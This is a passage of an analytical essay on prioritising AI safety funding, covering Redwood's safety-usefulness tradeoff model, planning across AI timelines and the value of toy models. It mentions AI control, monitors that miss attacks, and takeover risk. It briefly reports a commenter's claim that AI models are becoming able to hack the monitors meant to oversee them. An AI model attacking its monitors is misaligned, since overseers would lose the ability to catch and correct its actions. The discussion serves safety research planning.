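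**The calculation assumes that the decision won't change the probabilities.** GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets people explore how a safety breakthrough that everyone knows about could leave deployed systems just as risky as before. For example, a developer could halve the failure rate per task and then give the AI twice as many tasks. Ignoring such responses makes imperfect methods look too good if they also make AI more useful. Forecasts can change behaviour as well. RAND's researchers compare them to Moore's Law, the prediction of steady progress in computer chips, which became a target for the whole industry. A forecast of an early deadline could attract investment and bring the deadline closer, or alarm governments and push it back, so we don't know which way this biases the calculation.

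These biases don't predictably cancel out. A funder whose preferred method wins by a small margin should therefore check whether the largest bias favours that method.

### When developers trade safety against usefulness

Many safety researchers use a simple model to decide what to work on. In this model, a developer gives up some usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that reduce risk the most for the usefulness lost. Researchers can then help by finding safety measures that sacrifice less usefulness or by persuading the developer to give up more. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes when this model works and when it misleads.

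The model works for what Redwood calls a "rushed reasonable developer", one that shares the researcher's beliefs and values but can't slow down much, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. It can also work when the developer cares less about the risk, if the developer will make concessions up to some overall limit and the people asking for them choose which ones. Employees who threaten to quit might be in that position, since they know the company well enough to ask for the right measures and to see whether it keeps its promises.

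The model's results are misleading when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs differ from the developer's, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the developer then tries to satisfy those people. Suppose two measures would each slow development by 5 percent. One cuts the risk of takeover by 3 percentage points, and the other cuts it by half a point but is easy to show to a regulator. The developer may well choose the second, even though the first is six times as efficient.

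In theory, a legal limit on the yearly risk of takeover would give developers a reason to choose the efficient measure. Redwood thinks it is unlikely to work in practice. It expects companies to impose risks of 10 or 20 percent a year, which regulators would never knowingly permit. So if companies can show that they meet the limit, Redwood would suspect the risk assessment.

The funder's choice depends partly on who will use the method, because that affects how reliable it is. Monitoring that is 50 percent reliable when its inventors run it might be 30 percent reliable at a company that mainly wants to look careful, and the calculation favoured the robust method below 39 percent. Redwood prefers techniques that still work when the developer isn't very sincere. It favours AI control (methods meant to prevent harm even if the model is misaligned) partly because outsiders can test control more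 easily than alignment. A commenter replied that AI models are becoming good enough at hacking to attack the monitors.

Redwood's criticism is convincing, but it mostly limits what the tradeoff model can predict. Cost still matters even when political support matters more. A measure that is cheap, effective and easy to check has a good chance of being adopted whichever matters more.

### Choosing actions that do well across timelines

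The deadline is one of the least certain inputs, and some people try to make decisions that don't depend much on it. RAND's researchers recommend giving priority to actions that are valuable whenever advanced AI arrives, such as building the expertise to evaluate AI systems. Other actions make sense only if it arrives early or late, and the researchers recommend reviewing these as evidence comes in.

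The example below uses invented gains, in percentage points, for three projects that cost the same.

| Project | Gain if the deadline is early | Gain if the deadline is late |
|---|---|---|
| Quick improvements to monitoring | 4 | 2 |
| Slow theoretical research | 0 | 6 |
| Better ways to test safety methods | 3 | 4 |

Better testing is never the best choice for someone who knows the deadline, but it has the highest expected gain when the chance of an early deadline is between 40 and 67 percent. People who disagree substantially about timing could therefore still agree to fund it.

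*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues for planning across the whole range of dates when AI powerful enough to transform the world might arrive. Ord puts an 80 percent chance on it arriving between 3 and 100 years from now. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect, and he thinks there is a one in five chance that such AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80 percent of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early.

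The conclusion changes with the forecast. If the yearly chance stayed at the lower rate implied by the AI Futures Project's November forecast, the same book would keep only about 15 percent of its value. Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July 2026, reports that Ord's median date was 2038, although he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

A commenter on Ord's essay agreed that the dates are very uncertain but thought most people should still focus on early ones, because work aimed at an early deadline usually remains useful if the deadline is late, while the reverse is less often true. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples of work suited to each case. Detailed plans using techniques that are ready now are most valuable if AI arrives soon, while teaching students and building up AI safety work in China need more time.

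Doing reasonably well under either deadline can also become an excuse for avoiding a good gamble. In the table, better testing is at most 2 points worse than the best choice for either deadline, while each of the other projects can be 4 points worse. Someone who wants to minimise regret will therefore choose testing whatever the probabilities are. But if the chance of an early deadline is only 10 percent, theoretical research has an expected gain of 5.4 points, compared with 3.9 for testing. The interview *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong* (2026) lists choosing the plan with the least regret instead of the most impact as a mistake. An action that does well across timelines is a good default for someone who has no idea when the deadline will come, but a funder with evidence about timing should use that evidence.

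### Whether toy models are worth using

The best reason to do these calculations, despite their many guesses and simplifications, is that a formula can expose an assumption nobody had noticed. Fox and Sotala's comparison, for example, seems complete until someone writes it as a formula and has to fill in the baseline.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a deliberate inaccuracy that helps people see how something works. For example, a model which assumes that two monitors miss attacks independently makes clear why a second monitor can help. The inaccuracy is harmless as long as the assumption is true enough for the decision. But if a developer deploys a system because the two monitors would together miss only 1 percent of attacks,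 the decision relies on their independence, and somebody has to show that it holds.

The case against toy models is that they make guesses look authoritative. An official who reads that one method scores 44 percent and another 36 may never learn that most of the inputs were invented. An advocate can also adjust the inputs until their preferred method wins, and the result will look more objective than a plain statement of opinion. Barrett and his co-authors warn that a safety argument can seem coherent because its writers left out awkward facts or defined the problem too narrowly. A decision-maker could then understand every part of the argument and still answer the wrong question, for example by choosing the better of two methods when the system shouldn't be built at all.

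Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the guesses, though. A funder who calls monitoring "more practical" is still judging readiness and reliability, but in a way that is harder to check. It seems better to keep the calculation and report where the answer changes instead of the totals. An official who reads that monitoring is the better choice if it is more than 39 percent reliable knows what to investigate. Reporting the totals as "44 percent against 36" would imply precision that the calculation doesn't have.

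Barrett and his co-authors would also test whether the person making the decision understands it. That person should be able to explain the argument without help from AI, predict how it would change if a piece of evidence turned out to be weaker, and say what they don't understand and whether it matters. The researchers worked out such tests for two example decisions but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.
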